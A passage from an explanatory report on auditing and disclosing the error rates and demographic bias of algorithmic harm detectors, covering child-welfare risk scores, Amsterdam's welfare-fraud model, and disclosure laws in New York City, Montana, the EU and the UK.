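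Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped it in November 2023 and later said that continuing would have been hard to justify. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Stopping was reasonable, since the model offered no gain in accuracy to offset its bias. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias.

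### Tools that agencies dropped or kept

Illinois dropped its tool because of concerns about its accuracy. Rapid Safety Feedback scored children from 1 to 100 for their risk of death or serious injury. Gizmodo, citing the *Chicago Tribune*'s investigation, reported that the tool gave 369 children a "100 percent" chance but did not flag two children under two who died. Beverly Walker, who directed the state's child-welfare agency, ended the $366,000 programme in 2017 and said it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017). The *Tribune* also found data-entry errors and investigations that the tool had not linked to those of siblings. Eckerd Connects, the nonprofit behind the tool, stood by its model and blamed the state's data in its *Response to Chicago Tribune story*. If the data was at fault, the next model Illinois buys could fail for the same reason.

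Oregon gave two accounts of why it dropped its screening tool in June 2022. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the department told staff the change would reduce disparities in who gets investigated. But the department's spokesman told Willamette Week that biased results were not the reason (*Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse*, 2022). He said the score was incompatible with Structured Decision Making, the checklist the state was adopting. Oregon's decision is therefore poor evidence of whether separate thresholds worked.

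California gave a clearer reason for stopping. It had spent $195,273 developing its model, and a spokesman told the Associated Press that the state stopped because of what it found about racial equity.

Los Angeles County kept its tool, citing better safety and no increase in racial disparities at the three pilot offices (Los Angeles County DCFS, *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, 2024). Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, who include the tool's developers, estimated that deaths and near-deaths after high-risk investigations fell 23% compared with similar investigations at other offices. That is a large benefit if it holds up, but the county did not assign offices to the pilot at random.

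The finding on race is narrower than it may sound, because a tool can pass a test for increased disparity while leaving an existing gap unchanged. In the first months at the Lancaster office, Black children were the subject of nearly half of the flagged investigations but made up 22% of the city's children. The county added its last office in June 2026, so it will soon have no offices without the tool for comparison.

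### Monitoring after launch

A retest measures how one version of a tool performs on one set of cases. The fault that gave Allegheny County's staff wrong scores lasted more than two years, the county told the Associated Press. Testing the model alone would not have revealed it. To find it, someone had to recalculate a sample of scores and compare them with what staff saw on their screens.

How often to audit depends on the number of cases. If an agency sees 50 harmless cases a month from a small group, it needs four months to collect 200, which gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. Testing more often produces more false alarms about bias. Twelve monthly tests at the usual 5% significance level have a 46% chance of finding at least one gap that isn't there (1 − 0.95¹²). An agency that finds a suspicious result should first collect a larger sample, unless the possible harm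 is too serious to wait.

Retraining, a new threshold, a change in policy or a change in the people the tool assesses should prompt an audit, even if none is scheduled. The share of cases flagged is a useful early warning because measuring it requires no labels. In Amsterdam, it could have shown within weeks that the threshold was too low.

When developers retrain a model, the agency can run the old and new versions on the same recent cases. Any difference in their error counts comes from cases where they disagree. If the versions disagree on 3% of 10,000 cases, reviewers need to check only those 300 to see which version makes fewer mistakes, and for whom.

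Logs of staff decisions help explain the numbers. Los Angeles planned three months of monitoring from May 2026, in which managers would record whether staff reviewed each low-risk case, what they decided and why. The county would then check whether anyone reported the family again. This is a good design, but the published plan lists no comparison by race. Complaints are worth logging too, though they will mostly reveal false positives. Weerts counts an accessible way to challenge decisions among the factors that affect the risk of discrimination.

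Finally, someone needs the power to switch the tool off, preferably someone other than the project's manager. In Amsterdam, de Koning wanted to continue and Groot Wassink could overrule him. Before anyone has a result to defend, it helps to agree on how large a gap would be enough to suspend the tool. The agency also has to decide how staff will choose cases while the tool is off, and check that method for bias.

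## What must be published, and whether it helps

As of December 2026, none of the main disclosure rules in New York City, Montana, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires an institution to publish a harm detector's error rates by race or sex, even if it has measured them. The nearest equivalent is a New York City law on hiring software, and few employers have published anything under it.

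### What an audit report should contain

A useful audit report gives enough detail for a sceptical reader to judge the result and for another auditor to repeat the test. Some of that detail may already be in the developer's model card or datasheet.

| Contents | Why readers need it | Where else it may appear |
|---|---|---|
| Tool version and test date | The same text can get a different score after an update | Model card |
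| Purpose, and what a flag leads to | A false alarm may mean a phone call or a police visit | Model card, in part |
| Source of the labels | A test on biased labels can hide bias | Datasheet |
| Threshold | Error rates change with it | Model card, if the developer set it |
| Harmless and harmful cases in each group | Small groups give rough estimates | Model card, sometimes |
| Error rates by group, with margins of error | An average can hide a gap | Model card, often without margins |
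| Changes since the last audit | A gap may shrink because the test cases changed | Neither |
| Known failures | Staff can take more care with such cases | Model card |
| How to challenge a flag | The audit will not catch every error | Neither |

A good model card covers much of this, but the developer usually writes it and may not know what threshold a customer will choose or what the customer's staff will do with a flag. An audit report has to describe the tool as one institution uses it. Group sizes are easy to leave out, but readers need them to calculate a margin of error.

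Readers also need to be able to find the report. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for audits of hiring tools. They recommend that organisations send every audit to a public repository, keep old audits online, and publish results in a format that software can read.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Covers harm detectors? | Requires results by group? | Who checks? |
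|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 35 | Yes, at city agencies | No | Agencies certify their own entries |
| Montana's HB 178 | Yes, in government decisions that affect people's rights | No | A person at the agency reviews each case |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, on online platforms | Only by language, for the largest platforms | Outside auditors and regulators |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (postponed) | Some | Not in public | Mostly the developer |
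| UK algorithmic transparency records | Yes, in central government | No | Departments write their own records |

#### New York City and Montana

Local Law 35 requires New York City agencies to list their algorithmic tools every year. A tool belongs on the list if it uses machine learning or similar methods, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public. The March 2026 list has 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022. Few cities publish anything like it, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026).

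The list depends on agencies to report their own tools. At a council hearing in October 2024, Alex Foard of the city's technology office said it was "up to the agency" to identify them (citymeetings.nyc transcript, 2024). The office asks agencies to certify their answers. In August 2026, City & State reported that the state comptroller still considered the list incomplete and had found no formal process for the public to raise concerns.

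The council has passed laws that could change this. Its GUARD Act calls for citywide standards for fairness testing and independent evaluation, according to New York City Council (2025). It also requires a public list of the AI systems that the planned Office of Algorithmic Accountability has assessed before agencies use them. The office will take complaints and can order corrections, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024).

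The Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025), which limits how state and local government may use AI, relies on human review. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025), if a system's recommendation or decision could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges, someone in an appropriate position must review it and be able to reject it. The bill's sponsor told the Flathead Beacon that a worker would have to check a system's finding that someone was ineligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A child-welfare score that recommends an investigation would probably need the same check.

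The law also bans agencies from classifying people in discriminatory ways, according to *Montana*, an online summary of the state's AI laws. But it does not require agencies to measure whether their tools treat groups differently. A reviewer who sees one case at a time cannot detect a difference in error rates between groups, and may share the bias that produced the score.

The law's ban on AI surveillance of public spaces may matter more for some detectors. The ban has exceptions for finding missing, endangered or wanted people, according to the Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *AI Legislative Update*. A camera system that looks for aggression in a public square does not seem to fit any of them.

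#### Platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to report at least once a year on how they moderate content. The reports must describe the automated tools and give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. They also pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act, and publish the auditor's report.

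A breakdown by language is useful but leaves out many important differences. A single figure for German, for example, would hide the weaker results that Kim and colleagues found for Bavarian. The Act doesn't require separate figures for Arabic or Turkish, which many people in the EU speak, because neither is an official EU language.

Suppose a platform reports that 2% of its automated removals were wrong. If one group wrote 5% of the removed posts and 10% of those removals were mistakes, the error rate for everyone else would be about 1.6%. Readers could not see this gap from the published figure, even though it would be correct. The figure would also reflect precision, not the false positive rate. If the platform counted a removal as wrong only after a successful appeal, it would miss every mistake that the user did not appeal.

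#### The AI Act and the UK's records

The EU's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take steps against them. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, which would probably cover a tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check, but they don't include ordinary content moderation. Child protection isn't named in the list, so whether the Act covers a tool that scores families for risk may depend on how regulators interpret the entry on public services.

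Developers will have to tell the institutions that use a high-risk system, but not the public, how it performs for particular groups, where appropriate. For most of the listed uses, developers will also assess their own compliance. An amendment has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

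The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also highlights the need to document harms to demographic groups in training data, according to *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Developers need software to search large training datasets, so the researchers tested how well language models detect biased text. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model, missed 44% of the biased texts when it had no worked examples. Small models with further training did better, but the results still varied between demographic groups, so automated checks of training data can have demographic biases of their own.

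In the UK, central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. A record covers the tool's purpose, data, human oversight and risks, but it need not include error rates by group. The requirement is government policy, not a statute, and it does not bind local councils. Councils run children's social care in England, so this leaves a large gap in the coverage of harm detectors.

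### What a register entry contains

In January 2025, New York City's technology office began using Fusus CORE Elite AI, which analyses video from the city's cameras. It can send an alert when, for example, a person or vehicle enters a restricted area. The entry in the city's list identifies the vendor and who receives the alerts, and notes that the system runs continuously. It describes the training data only as "proprietary to the vendor". It gives no threshold, number of alerts or error rate, and does not explain how to challenge an alert.

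The entry for the ACS severe-harm model has more about the training data but no error rates. The entry for a chatbot on the school system's IT help desk does include performance figures, which show that it settles about 30% of calls without passing them to a person. The public can therefore learn more about how well the chatbot works than about how well the ACS model predicts child abuse. The chatbot's entry also gives two launch dates a year apart, a mistake that a careful reader outside the agency might have caught.

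After four public sessions at libraries in Queens, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation added questions to the form about how autonomous each tool is, how often staff use it and whether it has a public website. Adding questions about error rates would also be useful.

Even an entry with little detail can be useful if it leads someone to ask for more. ACS disclosed its model after the city began requiring these lists, and The Markup later obtained the internal audit. But publishing a tool's name on a city website does little to inform the families the tool affects. Several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of the ACS model from The Markup's reporters.

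### New York's experiment with mandatory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion tools, not harm detectors, but it is the best available test of whether a government can require bias audits. Since July 2023, employers in the city may not use certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner whose department enforces the law, told the city council that employers must also publish information about the audit. Employers must also notify applicants that they use the tool.

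The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that only score applicants, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, although other discrimination laws would apply.

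Like any comparison of flag rates, the ratio would be a weak test of a child-welfare score.

#### How few employers published audits

In the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

The students could not tell how many of the employers without a published report had broken the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. A missing report may also mean that the employer uses no such tool.

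Employers also have a reason not to publish. A low impact ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and the lawsuit might cost the employer far more than a fine. At the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, a single violation would cost $547,500 over a year.

Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening. The search may have missed some audits because the city keeps no public collection of them.

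#### What the audits left out

About half of the audits (53%) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. This is a point in the law's favour, since a test that looked only at sex would have missed them.

Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* people from a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies in the range

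*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

Suppose 50 more people had applied in the example of the men and women but did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 / 150, or 27%. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 90 / 150, or 60%. With the men's rate fixed at 50%, the impact ratio for women could be from 0.53 to 1.2.

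By this method, 70% of the published ratios that the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. The method assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which the researchers acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Even 28% leaves a lot of uncertainty in results that some companies presented as proof that their tools were unbiased.

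The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little real data, and some auditors used randomly generated scores. Random scores are about equal across groups, so they could not have revealed a bias in the tool. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

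In *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), auditors described difficulty getting the data they needed and worried that the law left room for companies to choose favourable results.

#### Who checked the audits

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. It received only two complaints about these tools in the period that the state comptroller examined (Hoodline, 2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The small number of complaints is therefore not evidence that applicants were satisfied.

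The department also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which might have helped it judge the audits. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

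*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or merely made it harder to monitor. A similar law for harm detectors would work better if it specified which tools it covered instead of leaving that to the institutions that use them. It would also need to make those institutions publish error rates as well as selection rates, and give a regulator enough staff to check them.

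### Secrecy and notice

Institutions have some good reasons for keeping details secret. If a platform published its list of banned words, people could evade its filter with spellings not on the list. If parents knew that hospital visits raised a risk score, some might avoid taking an injured child to a doctor.

These reasons do not justify keeping everything secret. The original ACS model used the mother's age and the family's district. A mother cannot change her age, and few families could move to lower their score, so concealing these inputs does little to prevent gaming. Error rates are even safer to publish, because nobody can evade a filter by learning that it wrongly flags one dialect more often than another.

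Privacy is a more serious concern when groups are small. If a county flagged three Native American families in a year and published how many of the flags were wrong, neighbours might guess which families the figures described. The county could combine several years of data before publishing. Leaving small groups out is simpler, but then the public can't see whether the tool treats them fairly. Local Law 144 lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so many audits give no ratios for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

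Telling a family about a flag could also put a child at risk. An abusive parent who knew an investigator was coming might coach the child or hide evidence. Local Law 35 therefore exempts information that would endanger safety or interfere with an investigation, according to AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Montana's bill had a similar exemption for police.

This danger is usually temporary. An agency could wait until it closes the investigation, then tell the family that a model flagged the case, what records it used, and how to correct them. The argument for secrecy is weaker for the ACS model, which scores families on the tenth day of an investigation, when most parents will already know about the investigation.

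Allegheny County gives a different reason for secrecy. When a judge asked to see a family's score, the county resisted because it did not want the score to influence the case, according to EFF, a digital rights group. EFF takes this as a sign that the scores are too unreliable for a court. But the county has a point, because a judge might give too much weight to a score that ranks a family against others and cannot prove what happened in its home. ACS also withholds its model's scores from investigators and from the staff who review flagged cases. The risk of influence is a good reason to keep a score from the people deciding a case, but it does not explain why the family's lawyer should not know that a model played a part in it.

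Lawyers can hardly challenge a tool if they don't know that an agency used it. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that nothing in the case files its lawyers receive suggests that ACS used such a model. Families may also be the first to notice an error in their file, such as another person's arrest. The New York Civil Liberties Union supports a state bill, the Digital Fairness Act, that would require agencies to tell people about automated decision tools and let them contest the result.

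Online platforms in the EU already have similar duties. When a platform removes a post, the Digital Services Act requires it to tell the user why and whether it used automation. The user can complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. An EU resident whose post is removed therefore has a stronger right to an explanation than a New York mother whose family a model flags for extra scrutiny.

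Notice does not help a child whom a tool misses, because there is no flag to report. Outsiders can find out whether the tool misses more children in one group than in another only if the agency publishes the tool's false negative rate for each group, along with how the agency learned of the harm the tool missed.
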